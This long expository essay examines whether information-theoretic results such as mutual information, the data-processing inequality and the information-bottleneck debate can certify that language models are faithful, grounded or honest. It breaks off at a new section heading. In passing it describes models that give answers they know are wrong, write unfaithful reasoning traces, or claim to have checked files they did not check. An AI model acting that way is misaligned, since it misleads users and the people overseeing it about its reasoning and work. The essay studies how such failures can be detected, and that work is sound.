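# How far information-theoretic guarantees support claims about model faithfulness

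## Mutual information, the data-processing inequality and the meanings of faithfulness

Information theory measures how much knowing one uncertain quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to study communication over noisy lines, and machine-learning researchers later used its measures to study neural networks. Many recent papers use them to argue that a language model can be trusted in a particular way, for example that its answers are based on the documents it received or that its stated reasoning is the reasoning it used. Whether the mathematics supports such a conclusion depends on what the theorem states and which kind of trust is being claimed.

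People often argue that a model's answer is grounded, meaning that a document supports it, because the model computed the answer from that document. On this view, the answer carries information from the document, and information theory governs how such information can flow. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) give a sophisticated version of this argument in *MaxIM*. Their system keeps a running summary of a long conversation or scientific paper, and is rewarded in training when the summary shares information with the text it condenses. The abstract presents this condition as a way "to ensure summaries are grounded".

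Their own experiments test whether the word "ensure" is justified. In one, the system tracked what users wanted across 500 test conversations, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared every claim in the final summary with the conversation. The untrained summariser contradicted its source in 11.04% of claims. Training on the information rewards alone reduced this only to 10.53%. The full method, which adds a reward for doing the task well, reached 4.27%, and removing the grounding term from the full method raised the rate to 6.48%. So the term seems to help in combination with other rewards, but rewarding shared information alone did not stop summaries from contradicting their sources.

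### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Take a large collection of documents, half of which report that a drug trial succeeded and half that it failed. A model answers "succeeded" or "failed" for each. Call the document's content X and the answer Y, and suppose the four combinations occur with these probabilities:

| | Model answers "succeeded" | Model answers "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Document reports success | 0.4 | 0.1 |
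| Document reports failure | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Before seeing any answer, a reader is split evenly between success and failure, which is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. After seeing the answer the reader can guess the document's content and be right 80% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is 0.722 bits. Mutual information is the difference:

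I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 0.278 bits.

Mutual information can also be calculated as a KL divergence. The KL divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q, and is zero only when the two are equal. For mutual information, P is the real table and Q is the table we would get if documents and answers had the same overall frequencies but were independent. Here, every cell of Q is 0.25, so the sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), which is again 0.278.

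Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), measures how much additional information X provides about Y once a third variable, Z, is known. It matters because different processes can produce the same table. Suppose users ask leading questions, and the hint in the question, Z, matches the document 80% of the time. A model that never opens the document and repeats the hint produces exactly the table above. Its answers have 0.278 bits of mutual information with the document, but zero conditional mutual information given the hint. A second model reads every document but misreads a fifth of them, independently of the hint. It produces the same table, but its conditional mutual information is about 0.18 bits.

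Something close to the hint-follower occurs in practice. In *GRIP*, Teng (2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation, where software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. Teng describes a failure called query dominance, in which the evidence is present in the pipeline but the answer follows the question and the model's memory. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) makes the general point that "retrieval is not automatically grounding".

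### The data-processing inequality

Three variables form a Markov chain X → Y → Z when Z depends on X only through Y. Whoever knows Y learns nothing more about Z from being told X. For every such chain,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof takes a few lines. By the chain rule, the information that a pair of variables gives about X is what one of them gives plus what the other adds. The pair (Y, Z) can be taken in either order:

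I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The Markov condition makes I(X;Z|Y) zero, so I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z), the information about X lost in processing Y into Z. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(X;Y) is at least I(X;Z). TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* explains that the loss is zero when Z is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it preserves all the information Y contains about X.

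Let X be the state of the world, Y a document about it and Z the answer of a program that uses only that document. The data-processing inequality then gives I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so the answer contains at most as much information about the world as the document does. This is only an upper bound, and a program that prints "succeeded" for every document satisfies it even though its output contains no information about the world. The inequality therefore can't show that an answer computed from a document is grounded in it, because grounding requires some minimum amount of information to reach the answer.

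The data-processing inequality is useful as an upper bound. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to the chain from the true answer through the visible prompt and the model's internal state to the output. The output cannot carry more information about the true answer than the prompt does, so when the answer depends on context missing from the prompt, a better model given the same prompt has the same limit. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that a model that reviews its own draft only by rereading it and reasoning about it cannot end up with more information about the correct result than its parameters and the task description already contained. Running the draft's code against tests adds new information and so raises the limit.

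Both arguments depend on drawing the chain correctly, which is easy to get wrong. A language model's parameters retain a great deal from its training text, so its answer depends on memory as well as the document, and the chain from world to document to answer does not describe it. The correct chain runs from the world to the document and parameters together, and then to the answer, which may well contain more information about the world than the document alone. Much of the trouble with faithfulness claims fits a criticism in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which calls data processing a theorem about a specified joint distribution and says the issue is "sometimes made to carry more methodological weight than it can support".

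### Few bits force errors, few nats force similar behaviour

Two further inequalities translate information into things a user would notice.

Fano's inequality concerns errors. Let X take one of M values, let someone guess X from Y, and let Pₑ be the probability of a wrong guess. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log(M − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Suppose a document names one of 1,024 equally likely compounds, which takes 10 bits to specify, and a model's internal notes carry 3 bits about which one. Seven bits of uncertainty remain, and every method of reading the compound off the notes errs at least 60% of the time. No cleverness later in the pipeline helps.

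TU Berlin cautions that the inequality can be loose when M is large, and a derivation in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows why. The remaining uncertainty is exactly the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, plus the error rate times the uncertainty about the right value when the guess is wrong. Fano's inequality replaces both parts with their largest possible values, but real mistakes are often less scattered than this assumes. The same derivation also gives the minimum information needed for a given accuracy. A model that names the compound correctly in 90% of cases must have at least 8.5 of the 10 bits. Having the bits does not guarantee accuracy, however, because they may be in a form that the model does not use.

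Pinsker's inequality limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between two conditions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, and it is at most √(D/2), where D is their KL divergence in nats. If a model's output distribution when given only a summary has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from its distribution when given the whole document, the probability of any answer or set of answers differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two conditions. That is a strong guarantee, but at 2 nats the inequality only limits the distance to at most 1, which is true of any two distributions.

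### Averages, symmetry and relabelling

Three properties of mutual information cause most of the difficulty when it stands in for faithfulness.

Mutual information is an average over a distribution of cases. Suppose a model names the right one of the 1,024 compounds 99% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. The mutual information is 9.82 of a possible 10 bits, but this high average doesn't help a user who received a fabricated answer. The average also depends on the collection of documents. If 99% of the trial documents reported success, even a perfect reader's answers would have only 0.08 bits of mutual information with the reported outcomes, because the outcomes would be so predictable. A low figure can therefore result from an inaccurate model or from documents that nearly all report the same outcome.

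Mutual information is symmetric: I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this along with the identity I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), in which X and Y are interchangeable. Its value therefore can't show what caused what. The same 0.278 bits could arise if the model read the document, if somebody wrote the document from the model's answers, or if both drew on a third text.

Mutual information is also unchanged by invertible relabelling. Any one-to-one renaming of the answers can be undone, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions and the information stays equal. If the two columns of the trial table are swapped, the model answers "failed" for four out of five successes, but the mutual information is still 0.278 bits. This is why an answerer who inverts every reply is a problem for schemes that reward information. Mutual information measures how well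 someone who knew about the relabelling could recover the document's content from the answer, but readers don't know about it and take "failed" to mean failed.

### Four things that go by the name of faithfulness

Writers use "faithful" for at least two different things, and often slide from there to two more.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, calls an explanation of a model's answer faithful if it matches how the model reached that answer. An explanation can be clear, plausible and even correct as an argument without being faithful. The thesis notes that because nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers test faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

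A grounded answer is one that the supplied sources support. Many papers also call this property faithfulness. *HalluGuard* (2025) distinguishes claims that contradict the context from claims that add information the context cannot verify. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes the usual score, the share of a text's individual claims that the source supports, because a model can do very well on it by asserting almost nothing. The paper instead proposes a benchmark of 7,253 decisions from Formula 1 races, where timing data provide a complete list of the relevant facts, so omissions can count against a model too.

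An honest report matches what the model believes, whether or not that belief is true. *FAITH* (2026) classifies responses by what the model knows and by whether it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines. Its categories include incorrect answers from a model that knew the correct one and correct answers from a model that did not know.

An answer is true if it agrees with the world. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that factual truth lies outside the model and that in the worst case no internal signal can certify it. It is easier to certify that evidence supports an answer, since this requires only the answer and an agreed body of evidence, but such support is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

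Each of the four properties can hold while the other three fail. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and supplies a travel guide that may be wrong.

| Only this holds | Guide's entry | What the model holds | Answer | Model's explanation | Actual cause of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | Canberra | Canberra | Melbourne | "You suggested Melbourne and I went along" | The user's suggestion |
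| Grounded answer | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | "I know this from general reading" | The guide |
| Honest report | Canberra | Melbourne | Melbourne | "It is in the guide" | Memory of training text |
| True answer | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra | "It is in the guide" | Training to contradict its own best guess |

The last row is contrived, though a lucky guess would come close to it. Correctness and faithfulness also diverge in real data. For *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its final answer, from four language models on questions of logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. The experts judged 185 of the 790 traces that ended in a correct answer unfaithful (23%), and 189 of the 393 that ended in a wrong answer faithful (nearly half). They could not see the models' internal reasoning and relied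 on visible signs such as skipped steps and selective justification, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but only a very large labelling error could make correctness and faithfulness coincide.

The same benchmark includes a detector built on information gain, which tests for faithfulness by measuring how the reasoning changes the probabilities of the model's output. On F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, it did worse than a random classifier in five of the eight combinations of model and subject that Shen and colleagues tested. Language models that judged the whole trace against a written rubric did much better on those combinations, scoring between 65 and 79. The information-gain result suggests that even when a text carries information about the answer, a separate argument is needed to show that the model reached the answer that way. But it covers only one method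 on two small models, so it does not show that information measures are useless for detecting faithfulness.

### Four questions to put to a guarantee

A formal guarantee is vacuous if it is true and excludes nothing of interest, either because unfaithful models satisfy it too or because its bound lies outside the possible range. It is informative if some unfaithful model would violate it and somebody can check it on a real system. Four questions separate the two:

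1. Would an unfaithful model also satisfy the claim?
2. Does the bound lie inside the possible range?
3. Can anyone bound the quantity from data, in the direction the claim needs?
4. Do the assumptions hold in the actual system?

The two theorems in *InEx* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) do not establish that a model is faithful. The method reduces errors in models that answer questions about pictures by feeding visual features back into the network's later layers. One theorem states that the network's internal state then shares at least as much information with the image as before, and the other concludes that uncertainty about the output falls. The paper infers from them that the method "effectively mitigates hallucination". But a model that swapped left and right in every description could satisfy both theorems, and an output can be certain and wrong. The paper also cites the data-processing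 inequality as a foundation, but that inequality only puts an upper limit on information, so it cannot by itself prove an increase. The better evidence is experimental and does not depend on the theorems. On one set of questions about which objects appear in photographs, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 88.7%.

Bounds outside the possible range are common because constants pile up in proofs. The main theorem of Jeong and colleagues limits how much reward an agent can lose by acting on a summary instead of the full history. With rewards between −R and R and a discount factor γ, which shrinks the weight of each later step, the expected loss is at most

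√2 · R / (1 − γ)² × √(information lost).

The experiments use γ = 0.9, which makes the factor in front of the square root about 141R. Total discounted reward lies between −10R and 10R, so no two strategies can differ by more than 20R. The bound reaches 20R, and so rules nothing out, once the summary loses 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the history's information about the task. Pinsker's inequality still gives a tight guarantee of 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but the rest of the proof multiplies that up to 20R.

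A bound can also fall within the possible range and still exclude very little. The same paper proves a bound on how often a summariser ignores its context and invents text. The bound falls as the mutual information between summary and context approaches the maximum the summary could hold. That maximum counts every possible string of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and is about 11,800 nats for a budget of 1,024 tokens and an assumed vocabulary of 100,000. Ordinary prose is far more predictable than random strings. If it carries 2 nats per token, then even for a summariser that never invents anything, the bound guarantees only that it invents text at most 83% of the time. The bound also covers only text invented independently of the context, so it does not count systematic misreadings of the context.

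Whether data can bound a quantity from above or from below is easier to overlook. A claim of grounding usually needs a lower bound on shared information, while a claim that something did not leak needs an upper bound. Jeong and colleagues train a summariser with a score meant to track the information between summary and context, and they show that its average equals the true mutual information minus one KL divergence plus another. Without the added divergence, the score would not exceed the true mutual information on average. With it, the summariser can raise its score by writing strings that the scoring model finds improbable in general, even if they carry no more information about the context. Jeong and colleagues give this as the reason why training on information alone drifted towards telegraphic text.

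Teng, by contrast, needs an upper bound on mutual information. To counter query dominance, it proposes passing retrieved evidence through a narrow, noisy channel, and it treats low mutual information between the channel's content and the question as a sign of success. An estimate designed to be an upper bound fell from 14.8 bits to 0.47. Because such estimators are biased, Teng relies only on the comparison between systems. It also calls the measure necessary but not sufficient, since a channel of pure noise would share nothing with the question either. The paper therefore adds an intervention, replacing the channel's content with random values. Accuracy fell by 35.3 points, which is direct evidence that the model was using that content.

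The assumption that fails most often is the Markov chain. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, considers several copies of a model that debate a claim over successive rounds. If each round depends only on the previous one, the debaters' text cannot gain information about the original evidence, and Shin concludes that faithfulness, in the sense of support by the evidence, cannot be expected to rise. The data-processing inequality no longer applies once the debaters can re-read the evidence, which Shin treats as the remedy. Even in a closed debate, Shin's conclusion does not follow from the inequality. The experiments score how well the evidence supports the separate claims in a response, and a debater can raise the supported share by deleting an unsupported claim, without gaining any information. In one debate format, the support score fell by 43% while accuracy stayed at 88% of its baseline,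 but this is an empirical finding about that format and does not follow from the inequality.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) has the same weakness. It uses the data-processing inequality and then Fano's inequality to argue that a model working from a verbal description of numerical records must make errors about them. The argument is sound for a model that sees only the description, but the paper concedes that one can put the records themselves in the prompt, and that this works for small, self-contained tasks.

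*The Compliance Gap* (2026) asks whether a reader of a model's text can detect that the model did not do what it promised. It defines a residual, the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict on average, and claims by the data-processing inequality that no rating based on the text alone carries any information about it. The proof adds a "regularity assumption" that the residual is independent of the text, which amounts to assuming the conclusion. Without that assumption, the claim is false. Suppose a model writes either "I checked every file" or "Done", equally often. It has always checked the files when it writes the first message, and has checked them half the time when it writes the second. The residual is then always zero after the first message and always plus or minus one half after the second, so a reader who sees only the text learns one bit about it.

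## The information bottleneck dispute: whether trained networks discard information

To say that a model relies only on the relevant part of its input is partly to say that it discards the rest. Researchers argued for years about whether anyone can measure such discarding, mostly in small networks that sort patterns or images into classes. The dispute grew out of the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. Let X be an input, Y the label to predict, and T a representation of X, meaning the internal numbers that a network computes from it. T depends on the label only through the input, so Y → X → T is a Markov chain. The method looks for the representation that minimises

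I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term of the information bottleneck objective penalizes information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. At β = 5, an extra bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds at least 0.2 bits about the label. An ideal representation would keep all the information in the input that is relevant to the label and discard the rest.

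Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the information bottleneck to deep networks and argued that a network has to compress its input in order to generalize, meaning to do well on inputs that were not in its training data. Their argument uses an upper bound on the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n training examples. The bound is proportional to K/√n, where K is the effective number of values the representation takes, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). Each extra bit the representation keeps about the input therefore doubles the bound. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", but this doesn't follow, because the error can be small even when the bound is large.

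### The experiment behind the two-phase claim

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tried to observe compression directly. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of twelve binary digits, each with a yes-or-no label almost fully determined by the pattern. The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron took a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passed it through an activation function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of the network from different random starting weights, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

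To measure information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and counted how often each combination of bins occurred across all 4,096 patterns. They then plotted each layer as a point in what they called the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical.

The points moved in two phases. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of the training method. After about 350 epochs, the average weight update was small compared with its fluctuations, so the weights wandered almost at random. The researchers argued that this wandering erases information the task doesn't need.

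Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning, but added that it would explain the field's success only if their findings held for general networks and tasks. However, when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label during the second phase, and the two researchers blamed the compression for most of the resulting overfitting.

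### Why the true value stays constant or infinite

These networks contain no randomness once training has fixed their weights, so T is a deterministic function of X. The value of I(X;T) follows from this in a few steps.

X is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns and determines T exactly, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T). The entropy of T depends only on which patterns produce identical outputs. If no two do, T has 4,096 equally likely values and I(X;T) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, whatever the weights are.

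Two patterns can produce identical outputs only if their weighted sums are exactly equal, because the tanh function is strictly increasing and so never maps two different numbers to the same value. For example, two patterns that differ only in having their first two digits swapped give a neuron the same sum only if its first two weights are equal. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) note in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the map is injective for all weights except a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. This holds even for narrow layers, because a single neuron can give thousands of patterns distinct outputs, with the differences appearing in the later decimal places.

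With continuous inputs, I(X;T) is infinite because X determines T to unlimited precision. If we divide the range of T into cells, the cell number gives some information about X, and each halving of the cell width adds about one more bit, without end. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the input has a continuous component and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, like tanh. The popular rectified linear unit (ReLU) is an exception because it outputs zero for every negative sum and so can merge inputs.

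Computers round numbers, but this rarely discards enough information to matter here. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues recalculated the information at full machine precision in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019) and found that most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers near the output lost information, and this happened very late in training, when some outputs came so close to −1 or 1 that rounding merged them.

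The falling curves of 2017 therefore can't have been changes in I(X;T). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged part of the problem, which is that mutual information is insensitive to how complex a deterministic function is, and they proposed adding noise to fix it. But their networks had no noise in the hidden layers, and the outputs were binned only in the analysis, not by the networks themselves.

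### What the binned estimate measures

The binned output is also a deterministic function of the input, so the estimate equals H(Bin(T)), the entropy of the binned output. This entropy is high when the outputs are spread over many bins and low when they fall into a few, so the estimate measures how spread out the activations are at the bin size the analyst chose.

A single neuron with output tanh(wx), where w is the weight, shows the effect. The input x takes the values ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 and ±2 with equal probability. For any nonzero w, the eight outputs are distinct, so the true mutual information between x and the output is 3 bits. The table gives the binned estimate in bits.

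| Bin width | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.81 |
| 0.0001 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Each column describes one fixed network. At w = 1, the positive outputs are 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.96. Bins of width 0.1 put the last two together, while bins of width 0.05 separate them. The estimate ranges from 1 to 3 bits depending on the bin width.

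In the row for width 0.1, the estimate rises from 2 bits to 2.5 and then falls to 1 as the weight grows. It falls because a larger weight pushes most of the outputs towards the flat ends of the tanh curve, where they share a bin. The rise and fall look just like fitting followed by compression, even though this neuron has no label to fit.

Saxe and colleagues worked out the same effect for a neuron with normally distributed input. With tanh, the binned information first rises with the weight and then falls towards 1 bit, while with ReLU it keeps rising. Training tends to increase weights, because a tanh network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function. The researchers then made the bins narrower near −1 and 1 for the network from the 2017 experiment. The compression disappeared from most layers, although the network and its training were unchanged.

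The number of bins also limits the estimate. Two neurons with 30 bins each have 900 possible combinations, or at most 9.8 bits, so the estimate for the last layer could never have reached the true 12 bits. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, repeated the experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and found that the estimates rose with the number of bins. For a ReLU network with 30 bins, later layers sometimes appeared to have more information about the label than earlier ones. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because, as Saxe and colleagues explain, each layer computes from the exact values of the previous layer and not from the binned ones, so the binned layers don't form a Markov chain.

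### Compression without generalization, and the reverse

Saxe and colleagues changed one component at a time to test whether a measure of clustering predicts how well a network generalizes. Replacing tanh with ReLU removed the compression phase from the hidden layers, but the network still generalized well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using an estimator that assumes added noise instead of bins.

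They also studied linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation function. If the inputs are normally distributed, so are the activations, and the information can be calculated exactly once the analyst assumes a fixed amount of added noise. One linear network generalized well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data both compressed and overfitted, so every combination of compression and generalization occurred.

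Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the proposed cause of compression, randomness in the weight updates. When they removed this randomness by training networks on the whole dataset at every step, the tanh networks compressed just as much.

Goldfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by constraining the weights so that most neurons stayed away from the flat ends of tanh. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, test error began to grow around epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still compressing. These are small networks on an artificial task, but a claim that compression explains generalization should hold for them too.

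Rescaling a network's weights can change its measured compression without changing how it generalizes. Suppose a hidden neuron computes 10X and the next neuron multiplies the result by 0.1. In a second network, the hidden neuron computes X and the next multiplies by 1. Both networks return X, so they generalize identically. If X has a standard normal distribution and the analyst adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden value, that noisy value carries 3.33 bits of information about the input in the first network and 0.5 bits in the second, so the second appears more compressed.

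One experiment by Saxe and colleagues partly supported the original theory. They trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, so the network did learn to ignore them, as the theory had predicted. The fall wasn't visible in the total information about the input, which rose during training. It also happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards.

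The evidence on ReLU was also mixed. During peer review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and offered a ReLU network that showed both the fitting and compression phases. A later group used a new estimator and also found both phases in that network. Goldfeld and colleagues built a small network with leaky ReLU, a variant that never flattens out, in which the activations cluster and the mutual information falls. The choice of activation function strongly influences clustering but doesn't determine it.

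### Networks that really lose information

Adding the noise to the network itself is one way to give I(X;T) a meaningful value. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use, so that each layer received the noisy output of the one before. On MNIST, the ordinary network and one with moderate noise (standard deviation 0.05) each made 50 errors on average, but at a standard deviation of 0.5 the number rose to 2,200.

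Such a noisy network can actually lose information. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated this with a single tanh neuron and four inputs, three from one class and one from the other. Early in training, the noise was too small to make the four outputs hard to tell apart, so they carried close to 2 bits of information about the input. As the weight grew, the three outputs from the same class moved closer together until the noise hid the differences between them. When those three are completely indistinguishable and the fourth remains separate, the outputs carry only 0.81 bits.

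The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 network. Information about the input fell when activations for inputs from the same class clustered, and the binned entropy followed a similar course. The earlier experiments had therefore measured a real effect, the clustering of activations, under the wrong name. But the link between clustering and information depends on the amount of noise. If the noise is large enough to blur the members of a class together from the start, their later clustering does not affect the information, which only rises as the classes separate.

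Lorenzen and colleagues took a different approach and made the rounding part of the network. They restricted each activation to 256 possible values during training, so the network computed with the rounded numbers and the mutual information could be calculated exactly on the dataset. For the 2017 task they found:

| Network | Output layer | Last hidden layer | Earlier hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
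| Tanh | Fits, then compresses | Fits and compresses | Almost constant |
| ReLU | Fits, then compresses | Fits, no compression | Fit, little or no compression |

These results partly support both sides, since compression was not merely an artefact of binning but was not general either. On MNIST, a network that had to pass each image through a layer of two neurons showed small compression phases, at an accuracy of about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95% accuracy and lost almost no information, even with the coarse rounding. This last result matters most for large models, because it suggests that networks with many neurons per layer can perform well while keeping nearly all the information.

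Lorenzen and colleagues also drew on a review by Bernhard Geiger to classify 21 earlier studies. Six had found a compression phase, six had not, and nine had mixed results.

### What the objective cannot distinguish

Even with perfect measurement, the objective itself would still be open to question. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) examines the common case in which each input has exactly one correct label. In this case, I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) or H(Y), and a representation that reaches the lower of these two limits is optimal.

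In the earlier example, half of the drug-trial documents report success. A simple program could read the outcome correctly, toss a coin, and output either the outcome or a blank. Its output would have 0.5 bits of information about the document and 0.5 bits about the outcome. No representation with 0.5 bits about the document could have more about the outcome, so the program is optimal even though it outputs a blank half the time. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that optimal mixtures of this kind exist at every level of compression up to the full entropy of the label. When they trained networks to reach intermediate levels on MNIST, one solution put eight of the ten digits into a single group and kept 1 and 7 apart, and other runs grouped the digits differently.

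They also found that if a network classifies every training example correctly, its later layers can drop information about the input but can't give up prediction in exchange for compression. Fano's inequality implies that the last layer of such a network has all the information about the label, and by the data-processing inequality, so do all the earlier layers. The 2017 paper had reported that layers do make this trade, and its report is not wrong for its own task, where the labels contained some noise.

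Amjad and Geiger add a problem that comes from relabelling, which they illustrate with two networks that score equally on the objective. In one, a single threshold separates the two classes, while in the other the classes alternate along the line and need a more complicated rule. In another example, two networks agree on every input that occurs in the data, but one changes its output abruptly just outside that range, and the objective still gives both the same score. Amjad and Geiger conclude that bottleneck-based training succeeds because of the changes people made to get it to work, such as adding noise or replacing the information terms with better-behaved ones.

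I(X;T) and I(T;Y) alone can't establish a model's reasons, because two networks can have the same values while using different parts of the input. Suppose a green logo appears on the first page of every document that reports success and on no others. One network reads the results section, and another looks only at the logo. If both reduce the document to a single bit, success or failure, they have the same I(X;T) and the same I(T;Y), and both are perfectly compressed. The difference would show only on a document whose logo, or lack of one, didn't match its results.

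### Newer bounds and reformulations

Some later work on the theory has proved what the early papers only argued. In 2023, Kawaguchi and colleagues derived bounds that connect the bottleneck objective to generalization, and later authors cite these as formal support for the idea that compression helps. The bounds improve on an argument from curves. Like the 2015 bound, though, they give only an upper limit on error, so a network that doesn't compress may also have a low error. A bound that grows with I(X;T) also excludes nothing when I(X;T) is infinite, so it is useful only when noise or rounding makes the information finite.

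Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, start from the clustering itself. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network, late in training, to give all training examples of a class nearly the same representation. Let v be the average squared distance between a representation and the mean of its class, after rescaling so that no representation is longer than 1. If the analyst adds a little noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate, then

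I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ v / (2σ²), in nats.

The left side is the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. As the classes tighten, v shrinks and the limit falls. Sakamoto and Sato also show that this tightening can happen long after the network fits the training data, depending on how strongly training penalizes large weights. That would explain a separate compression phase without invoking randomness in training.

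How much the bound excludes depends on σ. For 10,000 equally likely images in ten equal classes, the irrelevant information can't exceed 6.9 nats even without the bound. The bound therefore excludes something only when v is below 0.14 for σ = 0.1, or below 0.0014 for σ = 0.01. Researchers again choose the noise for the analysis, much as they choose the width of a bin.

A second theorem in the same paper avoids this difficulty because it doesn't use information. It bounds the error on new data using only v and the positions of the class means. For two classes, let m be how far each class mean lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The error rate is then at most 1/(1 + m²/v). If m = 0.5, the bound is 3.8% when v = 0.01 and 50% when v = 0.25. Both v and the class means must describe all possible inputs, and Sakamoto and Sato use a further bound to relate them to the training examples.

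In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) change the quantity instead. Their theory relies on synergy, the information that several features give only in combination. If Y is 1 exactly when two random binary digits differ, neither digit alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. Using a new complexity measure based on synergy, they found compression phases with five activation functions, while the original measure showed them only with tanh. Across image classifiers of different depths, a related measure of synergy had a correlation of −0.79 with the gap between training and test performance.

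That correlation is interesting, but the new compression phases can't confirm the old claim because they measure a drop in a different quantity. Westphal and colleagues still estimate information by binning. They say binning can introduce substantial error, but that better estimators would be too slow to run throughout training.

### Measured compression as evidence of faithfulness

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model ignores a user's hint and answers from a document. The developer measures how much information a late layer contains about the hint, finds that this amount fell almost to zero during training, and concludes that the hint no longer affects the answer.

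Showing that a trained network discards information requires an upper bound on I(X;T), but binning gives a lower bound. The binned activations are a function of the real ones, so by the data-processing inequality I(X;Bin(T)) is at most I(X;T). A high binned value therefore proves that the information is present, provided it is calculated from the true distribution, but a low value could mean either that the information is absent or that the bins are too coarse to capture it.

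A model may also be able to use information finer than the bins. In the one-neuron example with w = 3, the inputs 1.5 and 2 give outputs of 0.99975 and 0.99999, which fall in the same bin at a width of 0.1 or 0.05. But if the next neuron has a weight of 10,000, its input differs by 2.3 between the two, easily enough to change the answer. A model could therefore act on a hint that appeared lost in the measurement.

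The conclusion is much stronger if the noise or rounding operates while the model is answering. Noise of standard deviation 0.01 inside the network practically erases the difference between those two outputs, and by the data-processing inequality no later layer can restore it. Teng's noisy channel for retrieved evidence works this way, because the noise is part of the system and not just of the analysis. If a developer could prove an upper bound near zero on the information such a channel carries about the hint, and show that the hint has no other route to the output, a model that relied heavily on the hint would violate the guarantee. Without such noise or rounding, the developer would do better to change the hint and see whether the answer changes.

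## Whether language models keep or lose their input

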